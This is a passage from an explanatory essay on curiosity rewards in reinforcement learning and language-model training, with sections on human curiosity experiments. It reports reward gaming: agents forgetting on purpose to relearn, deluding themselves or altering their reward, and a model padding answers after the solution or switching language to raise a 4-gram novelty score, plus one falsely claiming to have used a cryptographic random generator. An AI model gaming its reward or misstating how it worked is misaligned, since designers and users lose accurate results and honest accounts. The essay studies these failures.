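Their mathematics doesn't capture this case. It describes data by the shortest program that can produce it within a time limit, and counts the time needed to run the program but not the time needed to find it. A short, fast program for the encrypted stream exists from the start, since the program can contain the key, so there is no late breakthrough in the theory. A real agent still has to find the key, and gets its reward when it does.

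Penalizing the agent for every bit that new data adds to its memory would remove the incentive, because the agent would lose a million bits of reward when the stream arrived and later gain back slightly less. But almost all other data would also produce a net loss, so the agent would usually do best by observing nothing. Designers could instead withhold reward for progress on data the agent has produced itself, but this would also exclude learning from experiments, which is how scientists produce much of their data.

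### Forgetting in order to learn again

An agent could also make its surroundings seem new by forgetting them. This happens by accident. In the game Jamesbond, for example, the opening screen became rewarding again because the curiosity network had forgotten it. Would an agent forget deliberately?

That depends on how the reward changes when the agent loses knowledge. Suppose an agent has reduced its error on opening doors from 10 to 6. It then erases what it has learned, which raises the error back to 10, and practises until the error is 6 again.

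| How the reward treats a rise in error | Forgetting | Relearning | Whole cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| As a loss | −4 | 4 | 0 |
| As zero | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| As progress, by taking absolute values | 4 | 4 | 8 |

Only the first rule makes the cycle worthless. The absolute values that Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi recommend would reward it twice. Information gain has a similar weakness. The divergence between old and new beliefs is never negative, so nothing offsets the gain from relearning. An agent that could reset its beliefs would earn the corridor's 50 or so bits on every walk.

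Ideal agents such as AIXI can't erase their own memories, because the theory gives them a permanent record of everything they have observed. In *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, Orseau and Ring (2012) drop that assumption and ask whether an agent would notice if its environment changed its memory. They don't consider an agent that forgets on purpose, but their analysis also tells us what a deliberate wipe would look like to the agent afterwards.

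An agent can check its memory for tampering by asking whether it would have taken the actions recorded there. This exposes clumsy forgeries, but not the deletion of the most recent memories. In one example, the environment lets the agent gather memories for a while, deletes half of the new ones, changes the last remaining observation, and repeats this forever. The agent never finds an action it wouldn't have taken. Similarly, an agent that wiped its own memory back to an earlier point would find nothing wrong and could explore the same rooms as if for the first time.

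A reliable clock would reveal the missing time. A forger would then have to invent plausible memories to fill the gap, which requires predicting the agent's actions. Orseau and Ring argue that reward-seeking and prediction-seeking agents eventually become predictable enough for a forger to fool them without limit, at least in some environments. They argue that a knowledge-seeking agent never becomes that predictable, so an environment can fool it only a finite number of times. They again offer an argument rather than a proof, and they mention a weakness in it, which is that a forger might be able to turn the true record into a false one without predicting anything.

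The knowledge-seeking agent also has no reason to wipe its own memory, because its score depends on how much it has ruled out by a certain date, not how often it has learned something. If the score uses the true history, seeing the same corridor again adds nothing, and if it uses only what is left in memory, the wipe lowers the score. In the example with 1,024 hypotheses, a full wipe would take it from about −0.001 back to −1. A designer who wants curiosity without deliberate forgetting could therefore reward an agent for how much it knows rather than for each thing it learns.

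The agent must also be unable to alter its reward. In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012), Orseau and Ring describe agents that are fully part of their environment and can propose their own next version, including its memory. In their theory, these agents are still evaluated on the true history. A real agent that computes its own curiosity reward must rely on records stored in the same hardware as the rest of the agent, so wiping its memory could change those records too.

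Schmidhuber's *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention* (2007) proposes that agents should store all their observations, calling the data "holy". This would stop an agent from deleting what it has seen, but an agent rewarded for compression progress could still delete its method of compressing the data and earn the reward again by rediscovering it. Preventing this would also require a permanent record of the shortest description the agent had ever found.

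### Caring about the world instead of the signal

In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), Bill Hibbard proposed a general defence against delusion boxes. The agent first infers a model of its environment from its actions and observations, then calculates utility, the quantity it maximises, from the state of the modelled environment.

Hibbard gives the example of an owner who can't currently see or hear their two dogs but is content, believing they are resting in the kitchen. A film about happy dogs wouldn't make the owner more content, because the owner knows it gives no information about the real ones. Similarly, an agent with an accurate model would predict that a delusion box changes its observations but not the world.

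*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) also concludes that an agent has no incentive to delude itself if its utility depends only on the state of the world behind its observations, but has a strong incentive to do so if its utility equals the observed reward. According to a footnote, Hibbard sees model-based utility as different in spirit from the version the paper analyses.

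Hibbard acknowledges that the paper supports the proposal with two examples but doesn't prove it for any broad class of agents. The agent also needs a good model. Hibbard replies in a short note, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (2013), that agents with bad models will have simpler problems than delusion boxes, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer.

The proposal works best for the reward-seeking and goal-seeking agents, whose designers wanted something to happen in the world. It is harder to apply to curious agents, because curiosity is about the agent's own knowledge. Hibbard sets aside knowledge-seeking agents as too specialised.

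A designer could still adapt the idea by listing the parts of the world the agent should understand, such as doors and movable objects, and rewarding it for how well its model describes them. Random images from a box would then earn nothing, because they carry no information about doors. Forgetting how doors work would lower the reward, and a cipher would earn nothing unless ciphers were on the list. But designers use curiosity largely because they can't write such a list. Hibbard says a model-based utility is impossible to define when nothing is known about the environment in advance.

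Hibbard's agents must also first learn their model. The paper gives them a separate training utility that rewards learning until the model is good enough for the model-based utility to take over. The designer can let the agent decide when to switch by checking how accurate its predictions have become. Curiosity would drive the agent during this training period, before the model-based utility can protect it. An agent rewarded for surprise could spend the period watching random images and never predict well enough to finish training. If the agent were rewarded for accurate predictions instead, it could finish almost immediately by making the box show a blank screen.

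## What happens when language models are rewarded for novelty?

A language model produces most of what it observes, because everything it writes becomes part of its later input. In reinforcement learning terms, the state is the question plus the answer so far. An action is the next token, which is a word or part of a word, and the policy is the probabilities the model gives to all possible tokens. The model draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats.

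Developers first train a model to imitate a huge amount of text, then use reinforcement learning to improve its answers. In maths, the extrinsic reward is usually 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. GRPO, a widely used algorithm, samples several answers to the same question and gives each one an advantage:

advantage = (its reward − the group's average reward) ÷ the group's standard deviation

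Training then makes the tokens in above-average answers more likely and those in below-average answers less likely. If all the answers are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question, like an agent that never reaches the key in Montezuma's Revenge. Varied answers within a group therefore help, but training tends to make them alike.

### Entropy collapse

Policy entropy is the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, averaged over the text it writes. In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025), Cui, Zhang and colleagues found that policy entropy drops sharply early in training unless researchers intervene, a pattern called entropy collapse. They trained eleven models. In the first 200 steps, about a twelfth of the training, entropy fell by 73% and the models made 76% of their eventual improvement.

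Suppose a model gives one token a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, for an entropy of 0.47 bits. If the likely token leads to better answers, training might raise its probability to 0.99, and the entropy falls to 0.08 bits. If the unlikely token works better and its probability rises to 0.3, the entropy rises to 0.88 bits. *Token-Level Policy Optimization* (2026) gives the general relation, which is approximately

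change in entropy ≈ −c · Cov(log π, A)

where π is a token's probability, A is its advantage and c is a positive constant. The covariance, Cov, is positive when likely tokens tend to have higher advantages. Cui and colleagues found that it stays mostly positive throughout training, so the entropy keeps falling. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, adds that the process feeds itself. A model with less entropy explores less and finds fewer new successes, so training reinforces an ever narrower set of answers.

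Cui and colleagues also fitted a curve to the relation between entropy H and test performance R:

R = −a·e^H + b

Here a and b are constants fitted to the data. Performance R reaches its maximum, b − a, when entropy H falls to zero. Lowering the entropy from 1 to 0.5 improves R by 1.07a, and lowering it from 0.5 to 0 adds another 0.65a. Higher entropy means worse performance on this curve, so simply making the model more random would undo some of its progress.

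The collapse also shows up in whole answers. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on a quality score alone. After training, the model gave an average of 2.08 answers with different meanings to the same prompt, down from 5.28.

The narrowing also spreads to questions that the model hasn't solved. In *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, Song, Kempe and Munos (2025) found that models in training tried fewer different answers to such questions than the original models did. The trained models eventually solved fewer training questions than the original models could with the same number of attempts.

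Some methods slow the collapse without rewarding novelty. A simple one is to raise the sampling temperature, which flattens the probabilities before the model draws a token. According to *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025), this postpones the collapse but doesn't prevent it. Cui and colleagues instead limit the updates on tokens with a high covariance. verl's *Recipe*, a page in the documentation of a training library, reports an average improvement over GRPO of 2.0% for a model with 7 billion parameters and 6.4% for one with 32 billion.

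### Do all models write the same thing?

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested whether different models also give similar answers. They collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests and measured the similarity between the answers' embeddings, on a scale where identical answers score 1. For a single model, the average similarity between answers to the same request exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two related models wrote identical mottos for a self-help page.

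These numbers partly reflect the topic and format that answers to the same request share. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found that between 20% and 32% of pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request also exceeded 0.8. The pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so shared topic and format explain only part of the similarity. Nobody has compared it with how similar people's answers would be.

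Schaeffer and colleagues also asked newer models for metaphors about time, and about 80% of the answers compared time to a river. The rest used many rarer comparisons, including a pickpocket and a glacier. They found that changing the prompt reliably made answers more varied, and this takes much less compute than retraining a model. However, a prompt can only bring out ideas to which the model already assigns some probability, while a novelty reward is meant to help it find new solutions during training.

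### Rewards for unusual text

The oldest approach is an entropy bonus, which rewards the model for being undecided about the next token:

r_i = −Σ π(v) · log π(v)

The sum covers every token v in the vocabulary, and the easiest way to raise it is to make unsuitable tokens more likely. Suppose a model is certain of the next token, and training moves 1% of the probability evenly onto 100,000 unsuitable ones. The entropy rises from 0 to about 0.25 bits. If this happens at every position, a 1,000-token answer has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of containing no unsuitable tokens.

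*Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) attributes the problem to the same two factors, the huge number of possible tokens and the length of the answers, and uses masks to restrict the bonus. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), also concludes that an entropy bonus with a fixed weight doesn't prevent collapse.

Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, reward the whole answer for being improbable under the model's own policy:

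r_i = −(1/T) · Σ log π(token t | the question and all earlier tokens)

where T is the number of tokens. This is the average surprisal per token, and its exponential is the perplexity. Unlike the entropy bonus, it depends on the tokens the model actually picked, so a wrong answer that the model was very sure of gets a smaller bonus than a hesitant one.

Other methods compare answers in an embedding space. A common measure of the distance between two answers is

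distance = 1 − cos(z, z′)

where z and z′ are their embeddings and cos is the cosine of the angle between them. *ExTra* (2026) keeps the embeddings of earlier answers to each question in memory and gives a bonus to new answers that differ from them, provided they are correct.

Researchers have also adapted the count bonus and random network distillation (RND). Song and colleagues use the 1/√N bonus, where N is the number of times the model has given the same final answer to a question. *Navigate the Unknown* (Gao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) applies RND to the question and the complete answer. MERCI, a method described in the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), estimates pseudo-counts for whole chains of reasoning. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) applies the intrinsic curiosity module to each token.

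Li and colleagues' method, DARLING, multiplies quality by diversity:

r = quality × diversity

A classifier trained on human judgements groups answers to a prompt by meaning. An answer's diversity is the share of the other answers that differ from it in meaning. If two of four jokes about programming use the same pun about bugs and the other two are distinct, the first two each have a diversity of 2/3 and the others each have a diversity of 1. The reward multiplies diversity by quality, so a worthless answer gets no reward for being different.

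| Method | Model | Measure | GRPO alone | With the novelty reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues, perplexity | Qwen3-4B | Average accuracy on four maths tests | 48.2% | 50.6% |
| Gao and colleagues, RND | Qwen2.5-3B | Accuracy on an arithmetic puzzle | 38.7% | 47.4% |
| Li and colleagues, quality × diversity | Qwen3-4B | Accuracy on four maths competitions, one attempt | 23.4% | 26.9% |
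| Same | Qwen3-4B | At least one correct answer in 128 attempts | 53.4% | 61.0% |
| Same | Llama-3.1-8B | Distinct answers per prompt | 2.08 | 5.49 |

In the second row's puzzle, the model has to reach a target number by combining four others. Gao and colleagues also report a 22% improvement on the 2024 AIME, a maths competition for school students, but that is 11 correct answers out of 30 instead of 9. DARLING's results are more convincing because accuracy and variety both improved, and did so again in larger models.

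It's less clear what the RND bonus measures. Gao and colleagues' target network uses random weights to reduce a chain of reasoning to a single number. The predictor's error can show that a text is unlike earlier ones, but there is little reason to expect it to reflect a new idea rather than a new arrangement of words. A control with random bonuses, like the one Pathak and colleagues ran in Doom, would help show whether the novelty signal matters.

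### Talking on after the answer

Li and colleagues also tried a diversity score that needs less computation and ignores meaning. It measures the share of an answer's four-word sequences (4-grams) that appear in no other answer to the same question. In maths, the Qwen model learned to raise this score by writing in another language or by adding remarks about the problem's difficulty. In one example, it gave its final answer and then discussed which parts were tough, what it had learned and how it would rate the question.

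Suppose an answer has 200 4-grams, 50 of them new, so its novelty score is 0.25. Adding 300 new 4-grams after the solution raises the score to 350/500, or 0.7. Switching to another language raises the score even more, because a Chinese solution shares almost no 4-grams with English ones.

Li and colleagues multiplied this score by correctness, so the model received no reward for novelty in wrong answers. This didn't prevent the rambling, because the checker evaluates only the final answer and the rambling came after it. First-attempt accuracy fell slightly, from 23.4% with no diversity reward to 22.5%. The classifier, which compares what the answers mean, was the effective safeguard.

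Rewarding RND's error at every token can also encourage longer answers. Only long answers reach a 600th token, so the predictor trains mostly on short opening passages. Its error therefore stays high on long texts, which keep earning a bonus. Gao and colleagues found that this version severely reduced performance, and replaced it with one bonus per complete answer. Even so, their model's answers became longer than those of a model without the bonus. They see this as a sign of more complex reasoning, but RND's error may also just be higher on longer answers.

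### New words for the same idea

In general writing tasks, the 4-gram reward trained the model to say the same things in different words. About 96% of 4-grams were distinct under either reward, but the 4-gram model produced only 3.59 answers with different meanings per prompt, compared with DARLING's 5.49. A model that judged the answers rated both sets about equally highly.

Conversely, embeddings can fail to distinguish different ideas. Before choosing perplexity, Dai and colleagues tried to count reasoning chains by sorting their embeddings into cells. Most chains fell into the same cell or neighbouring ones, so the counts were of little use for identifying new ones.

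Even with DARLING, some of the added variety was of doubtful value. When asked to pick a number from 1 to 100, the original model answered 53 four times. After training, it answered 53, 73, 67 and 53, but in three of those answers it claimed to have used a cryptographically strong random number generator. Nothing in the example suggests that it had access to one. The diversity reward may have encouraged these claims, although the quality score could also have favoured answers that sounded knowledgeable.

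### Unusual wrong answers

Song and colleagues' count bonus rewards rare final answers, whether right or wrong. It helped models solve more questions during training but didn't consistently improve their results on new ones. The researchers suspect that the models spent too much time repeating wrong answers. A maths checker marks a given answer the same way every time, so repeating a wrong answer teaches the model nothing new. The bonus is still 0.71 for the second attempt at that answer and 0.5 for the fourth.

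A model could also earn the bonus by keeping its reasoning unchanged and writing a different number at the end. To prevent this, Song and colleagues exclude the final answer from the training update, so the update trains only the reasoning before it. They also subtract a constant from the bonus. With a constant of 0.5, an answer earns a positive bonus the first three times the model gives it and a negative one from the fifth time on. This version improved test results. Another version, which penalises repeated answers within the current group, kept answers more varied at the end of training.

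Researchers disagree about whether wrong answers should earn a novelty bonus. ExTra gives them none, to avoid encouraging what the paper calls "diverse failures". *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) also restricts its bonus to correct answers. It measures their surprisal under a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning, because a measure based on the current model would drift during training. But if a model has never solved a question, a bonus for correct answers can't help it explore. For such questions, ExTra has the model start again from part of an earlier attempt.

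Gao and colleagues do the reverse and reward novelty only in wrong answers, where the model most needs to try something else. If one of five answers is correct, its advantage is 2 and each wrong answer's is −0.5. Early in training, the novelty bonus can be as large as 0.5, so it can at most cancel the penalty for being wrong. If all five are wrong, their advantages are zero, and the bonus makes the most unusual wrong answer more likely. This may eventually lead to a solution, but until then the model learns to give unusual wrong answers. The bonus shrinks during training, which limits the damage.

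The perplexity bonus has a similar weakness, since an answer can be improbable because it is bad. Dai and colleagues therefore cap the bonus in proportion to the extrinsic reward:

r = r_e + ω · min(|r_e|/κ, α·r_i)

where κ sets the cap, α scales the bonus and ω is a weight that shrinks during training. If ω = 1 and κ = 4, a correct answer worth 1 point can earn at most 0.25 more, however strange it is. If a wrong answer costs 1 point, the bonus can reduce the loss only to 0.75. When the researchers kept ω constant, the average accuracy was 48.2%, the same as without any bonus.

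Training without the bonus can also make a model overconfident in its wrong answers. Dai and colleagues' model became equally confident in its wrong and correct answers during ordinary GRPO training, but remained less confident in the wrong ones when trained with the perplexity bonus. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that models with more severe entropy collapse had less reliable confidence. A modest reward for surprise can therefore make a model's confidence a better indicator of whether its answers are correct.

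### Gibberish and fluency penalties

Too much randomness produces gibberish, and Jiang and colleagues note that high sampling temperatures tend to make text incoherent. A common guard is a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually a frozen copy from before reinforcement learning:

r = r_e + β·r_i − λ · D(π‖π_ref)

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, π_ref is the reference model's policy and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty discourages gibberish because the reference model gives it a very low probability, but it also discourages useful discoveries that are unlikely under the reference model. In Gao and colleagues' arithmetic puzzle, a penalty weight of 0.01 cut GRPO's accuracy from 38.7% to 17.8%, even without a novelty reward.

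Multiplying novelty by quality is gentler, but it depends on a good measure of quality. Maths has a reliable checker for final answers, but stories need a judge, which is often another language model. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) reports that models trained on their own judgements inserted non-English tokens into stories. One opening sentence about a reporter turned into a string of underscores and symbols. The training used no novelty reward, so a quality score can itself reward gibberish, and multiplying it by novelty wouldn't fix that.

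### Is the model its own noisy television?

When a language model answers a question by itself, its only randomness comes from sampling its own tokens, whereas a television showing static is an outside source of randomness. If the model always chose the most likely token, it would give the same answer to the same question every time. All the noise is therefore action-triggered, unless the model can also search the web or run programs whose results it can't predict.

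The television comparison fits the perplexity bonus well. An agent watching a television has an average surprisal of H(p) + D(p‖q), where p is the distribution of what the television shows and q is the forward model's predicted distribution. A language model samples each token from the same distribution π that is used to calculate the token's surprisal. The second term is therefore D(π‖π) = 0, and the average bonus for the next token is the entropy H(π).

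A language model that maximised only its own perplexity would be rewarded purely for randomness, whereas an agent in front of static at least starts out with something to learn about the rest of the building. The model could increase its reward by flattening its probabilities, without learning anything. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the maximum is 16.6 bits per token, which the model would reach by choosing every token with equal probability.

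In practice, the reward for correct answers counteracts novelty seeking by making the model more predictable. The closest case to an agent stuck at the television is Dai and colleagues' experiment with a constant bonus, in which the model's entropy kept fluctuating. Even then, the model answered as accurately as one without a bonus. The maze agent was rewarded for the goal only when it got there, whereas a maths checker marks every answer the model completes.

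Other novelty rewards depend less on the model's own randomness. Dai and colleagues also tested a bonus based on how much an ensemble of value estimates disagrees about the reward an unfinished answer will earn. This bonus reflects ignorance about which lines of reasoning work, and it fell steadily during training. With 16 estimates, it raised average accuracy from 46.5% to 48.6%.

Count-based bonuses depend on what the method treats as a repeat, just as they did for agents facing random pixels. A long answer almost never appears twice word for word, so a bonus for new wording could continue indefinitely. But Song and colleagues found fewer than 50 different final answers per question on average, even after many attempts, so a bonus for new final answers soon fades. This works only because a maths problem has a short final answer that a program can compare with others. According to the survey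 that describes MERCI, it is still an open question whether counts and prediction errors reliably identify meaningful novelty in a whole chain of reasoning.

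## Is human curiosity better at avoiding cheap surprise?

Few people would watch a screen of static for long, which suggests that human curiosity has some protection against the noisy-TV problem. Psychologists have tested this by watching what infants, children and adults do when they can learn more from some of the things in front of them than from others. People generally do better than an agent rewarded for raw surprise, but some of the same things distract them.

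### When infants look away

Infants can't say what interests them, so researchers measure how long they keep looking. Kidd, Piantadosi and Aslin (2012), in *The Goldilocks Effect*, showed 42 infants aged 7 to 8 months a series of animated boxes. Each box kept opening and closing until the infant looked away for more than a second. The chance of seeing a toy inside ranged from 0 to 100%, depending on the box.

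Kidd and colleagues calculated the surprisal of each opening with a simple model that learned from the earlier ones. The model started with a count of one for the toy and one for an empty box, so after four openings with the toy, it gave the toy a probability of 5/6. Another opening with the toy then had a surprisal of 0.26 bits, while an empty box had a surprisal of 2.6 bits.

The infants were most likely to look away when the surprisal was very low or very high, and least likely at about 1.25 bits. The effect was small. An increase of one standard deviation in squared surprisal, which is large at both extremes, made looking away about 5% more likely, and chance alone would produce a result this strong about one time in twenty. In a second experiment, 30 infants watched toys pop out of three boxes, one at a time. The same pattern was much stronger, with an increase of 31%, or 43% when the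 model also included which toy had come just before. *The Goldilocks Effect in Infant Auditory Attention* reports a similar preference for sounds.

An agent with this preference would avoid both a blank wall and a screen of static. But it could still get stuck opening a box that shows its toy at random half the time, because each opening gives 1 bit of surprise, which is close to the amount the infants liked best.

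The infants didn't get stuck, and watched for the full 60 seconds in only 2.4% of trials in the first experiment and 5.4% in the second. Tiredness or boredom probably contributed to their looking away. In the second experiment, the chance of looking away rose by about 3% with each new display and had more than doubled by the last of the 32.

### Surprise or learning?

Medium surprise often comes with something to learn, so Kidd and colleagues' results don't settle whether the infants wanted the surprise or the learning. Poli, Serino and colleagues (2020) separated the two in *Infants tailor their attention to maximize learning*. Fifty 8-month-olds watched sequences of trials in which a shape appeared in the middle of a screen and then in one of four corners. Each sequence had one most likely corner, where the shape reappeared in 100%, 80% or 60% of trials. The sequence ended after 15 trials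 or when the infant looked away.

Suppose a model first gives each corner a probability of 25%, then raises this to 40% for the top left corner after the shape appears there once. That first appearance has a surprisal of 2 bits and an information gain of about 0.08 bits. If the shape appears in the top left ten times in a row and then somewhere else, the last move has a surprisal of 3.8 bits but an information gain of only about 0.03 bits. The Donders Institute's *How Infants are master learners* explains that an unexpected move late in a sequence can be surprising without teaching the infant anything new.

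The infants kept watching while there was a lot left to learn, and this mattered more than surprise or predictability. In *Individual Differences in Infants' Curiosity Are Linked to Cognitive Capacity*, de Boer, Poli and colleagues (2025) found much the same in a sample of 60 that included some of the same infants. The effect of information gain on looking time was about three times its standard error, while the effect of surprise was smaller than its standard error and could easily be due to chance. The infants also looked longer during less predictable sequences, even after the researchers accounted for information gain, so they may be mildly attracted to noise.

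In every sequence, the shape appeared in one corner more often than in the others, so no sequence was pure noise. The experiment is therefore good evidence that infants respond to learning, but it doesn't test whether they would leave a source of surprise that teaches them nothing.

De Boer and colleagues also gave the children an intelligence test at age three and a half. How closely a child's looking had followed information gain in infancy explained 22% of the variation in scores. But the link appeared only among the most curious third, and the researchers found no link in the simpler analysis they had planned in advance. It is too early to say that this kind of curiosity makes children more intelligent.

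### Adults and an unlearnable task

In *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021) included pure noise among the options people could explore. They analysed the choices of 382 adults who played an online game about four families of monsters. On each turn, the player picked a family, guessed which of two foods one of its members liked, and found out whether the guess was right. In three of the families, the monsters' appearance determined which food they liked. In the fourth, the computer picked the food at random every time, so there was no rule to discover.

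Each player practised 15 times with each of the four families and then chose freely among them for 250 turns. Ten and colleagues told 196 players to learn as much as they could about all four families and to expect a test. The other 186 could play as they liked. The table shows how each group spent its turns.

| What determined the food | Told to learn | Free to play |
|---|---|---|
| The only feature that varied | 20.6% | 33.0% |
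| One of two features that varied | 19.3% | 21.4% |
| A combination of two features | 23.2% | 22.2% |
| Chance | 36.9% | 23.4% |

The players who were told to learn spent more than a third of their turns on the random family, where there was nothing to learn. They had some reason to, since nobody had told them that one family was random, and a player who gave up quickly might also have missed the hardest rule, as a noise filter can. Of these 196 players, 88 mastered all three learnable families, compared with 52 of the 186 free players.

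To find out what guided these choices, Ten and colleagues modelled the attraction of each family as

attraction = w₁ × share of correct guesses + w₂ × learning progress

The share of correct guesses covers the player's last 15 turns with that family. Learning progress is how much that share changed between the earlier and later parts of those 15 turns. The weights w₁ and w₂ differ from player to player. The model with both terms fit best for 71% of the players who were told to learn and 74% of the free players. People therefore seem to track their progress, as an agent with a learning-progress reward does, even when no one tells them to.

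The model leaves a lot unexplained. Judging by its fit statistics, it typically gave the family a person chose a probability of about 38%, compared with 25% for picking at random. The average weight on learning progress was close to zero in both groups, but it varied widely between players. Some clearly pursued progress, while others ignored it or moved away from it.

Players who did pursue progress learned more. Among those guided mainly by progress, 64% mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35% of those guided mainly by low scores. The second group kept returning to whatever they were worst at and spent more time on the random family. Skill may explain some of the difference in mastery, because a player has to be good at finding the rules to experience much progress.

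In *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, Poli, Meyer and colleagues found that people stayed longer with a series of events when they were making more learning progress. But when people chose what to look at next, they also considered how new each option looked.

### Fifty random pictures

*Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments* (Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger evidence that people are drawn to noise. Its experiment closely resembles the maze with a channel button. Participants moved through a network of 58 pictures by clicking one of three disks under each picture. Six pictures formed the route to a goal, and two were traps that delayed anyone who entered them. The other 50 formed a random region.

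Participants could enter this region from the fourth picture on the route, where one disk led to a random picture from the 50. From there, two disks led to another random picture and the third always led back to the route, so a participant could leave at any time with a single click.

Participants had to reach a goal five times. They knew that there were three goals, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, but the route practically always led to the same one. The chance of reaching either of the others was about one in 100 million. The reachable goal was worth 2 francs for 21 of the 57 participants in the analysis, 3 francs for 19 and 4 francs for 17.

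People stayed in the random region partly because they hoped for a bigger reward. The less their first goal was worth, the more time they later spent there, with a correlation of about −0.5. Those who had found the 2-franc goal had reason to look further, because finding the 4-franc goal straight away would have earned them 8 francs more over the remaining four rounds. But they searched about as long in the last round as in the second. An ideal information-seeking agent would have learned how the region behaved and stopped exploring it.

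Hope can't explain all of it, because some people kept going back even after they had found the 4-franc goal. Most participants weren't lost either, since 30 of the 57 drew the whole route correctly when asked to map it afterwards.

Modirshanechi and colleagues then compared four models of the participants' choices: three based on novelty, information gain, or surprise, and one without curiosity. Novelty, meaning how rarely someone had seen a picture, best explained most participants' choices, with information gain second. The novelty model correctly predicted more than 40% of clicks in the first round and more than 60% in the last, compared with 33% for random guessing. The random region had 50 of the 58 pictures, so it contained most of those a participant had rarely seen.

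The experiment may underestimate how stuck people can get. The researchers excluded four participants who needed more than three times their group's average number of clicks, taking this as a sign of inattention. Three of the four had already found the best goal, and they may have been the people most attracted to the random pictures.

On the other hand, participants lost only time by making extra clicks, and they had little else to do in the experiment. The task may also have encouraged novelty seeking. *Novelty is not surprise*, which describes an earlier experiment by the same group, notes that it is natural to look for a hidden reward in unvisited places, and that people asked to draw an accurate map might explore differently.

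Modirshanechi and colleagues acknowledge that their random region is unlike a screen of grey static, and compare it to changing channels or endlessly scrolling through social media videos. People may resist static mainly because every frame looks the same to them. Random photographs look different from one another, and they also trapped several agents that had handled simpler noise.

### Paying for useless information

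People will even accept pain to learn something they can't use. *When knowledge hurts* reports an experiment in which participants could find out the result of a coin-flip lottery early if they agreed to a painful stimulus. The result was already fixed, so knowing it couldn't improve their chances. They agreed less often when the pain was stronger, but still accepted high pain in nearly half of the trials. In earlier experiments, people gave up small amounts of money or made a physical effort for similar information.

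The participants were more likely to want to know the result of a coin flip when they could expect to win more, or when the two possible prizes were further apart. A reward for information gain would be the same for every flip, so information gain alone doesn't explain this difference. People seem to care more about a fact when more depends on it, even if they can't act on it.

A person who finds important facts more interesting has a reason to leave the wall of random tiles early, which a reward for information gain doesn't provide. However, people may want to know partly to end the suspense. The researchers found some signs that more anxious people sought the information more often, especially when the pain was mild.

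### People and agents in the same game

All these experiments used small artificial tasks, and none included a trained agent facing the same choices. *Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 adults, 26 children aged 8 to 12 and several kinds of agents in Crafter, a game similar to Minecraft. Players gather food and materials, make tools and fight monsters. Some discoveries depend on others. For example, a player needs wood to make a pickaxe and a pickaxe to mine coal.

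The human players had never seen the game and could play for up to 20 minutes, with no score and no instructions about what to achieve. The researchers trained 13 agents with each of three rewards. NovelD uses random network distillation to reward an agent for crossing from familiar into unfamiliar territory. APT, which Joseph and colleagues also tested, rewards an agent for spreading out over many states. The third was an extrinsic reward for achievements, such as making a tool.

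Adults did better than both kinds of curious agents on all five measures of exploration, which covered the number, variety and difficulty of their achievements and how much of the map they saw. Children did about as well as NovelD but saw more of the map. Adults took only about 2,700 actions on average and children about 1,300, while each agent had a million. The agents rewarded for achievements matched the adults in achievements per game, so the same learning algorithm could achieve more with a better reward.

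Lidayan and colleagues also measured three possible motives for exploration. The first is the entropy of a player's visits, which is high when the player spreads them over many states. The second is information gain, which they approximated by counting how often a player had tried each action in each state, giving less credit for each repetition.

The third is empowerment, which measures how much control a player has over what happens next. It is the largest amount of information that the choice of action can carry about the next state:

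E(s) = max I(next state; action | s)

Here I is mutual information, the number of bits one thing reveals about another, and the maximum is over all ways of choosing between the actions. Suppose a remote control has four buttons. If each button always brings up its own channel, the choice of button determines the picture, and the empowerment is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. If every button brings up a random channel, the choice has no effect on the picture, and the empowerment is zero.

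A reward for empowerment would therefore give an agent no reason to keep pressing the random buttons. But the agent would still receive 2 bits of reward at every step for standing next to the working remote, even after it had learned what all four buttons did.

| Measure | Adults and the trained agents | Children and the curious agents | Linked to achievements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | Adults higher | Children higher than APT | In adults and children |
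| Information gain | Adults higher | About equal | In adults only |
| Empowerment | Adults higher | Children lower than NovelD | In adults and children |

Children may have gained information without achieving much because they tried many actions that had no effect. The preprint of *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2025) reported that only entropy and empowerment were consistently linked to people's progress. The published version also reports a link between information gain and progress in adults, so the evidence against information gain is weaker than it first appeared.

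Entropy rose quickly at the start of play and then levelled off, while empowerment kept rising steadily. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that an agent might do best by seeking variety first and control later. This suggestion is untested because they didn't train an agent to seek empowerment, which takes too much computing power to calculate.

The links also don't show that people were trying to increase entropy or empowerment. The researchers defined a state by what the player was facing and carrying, and any improvement in the player's condition. Making a pickaxe changes what the player is carrying, which creates a new state, so players with more achievements will tend to have higher entropy whatever their motives. Making a tool also gives the player new ways to affect the game.

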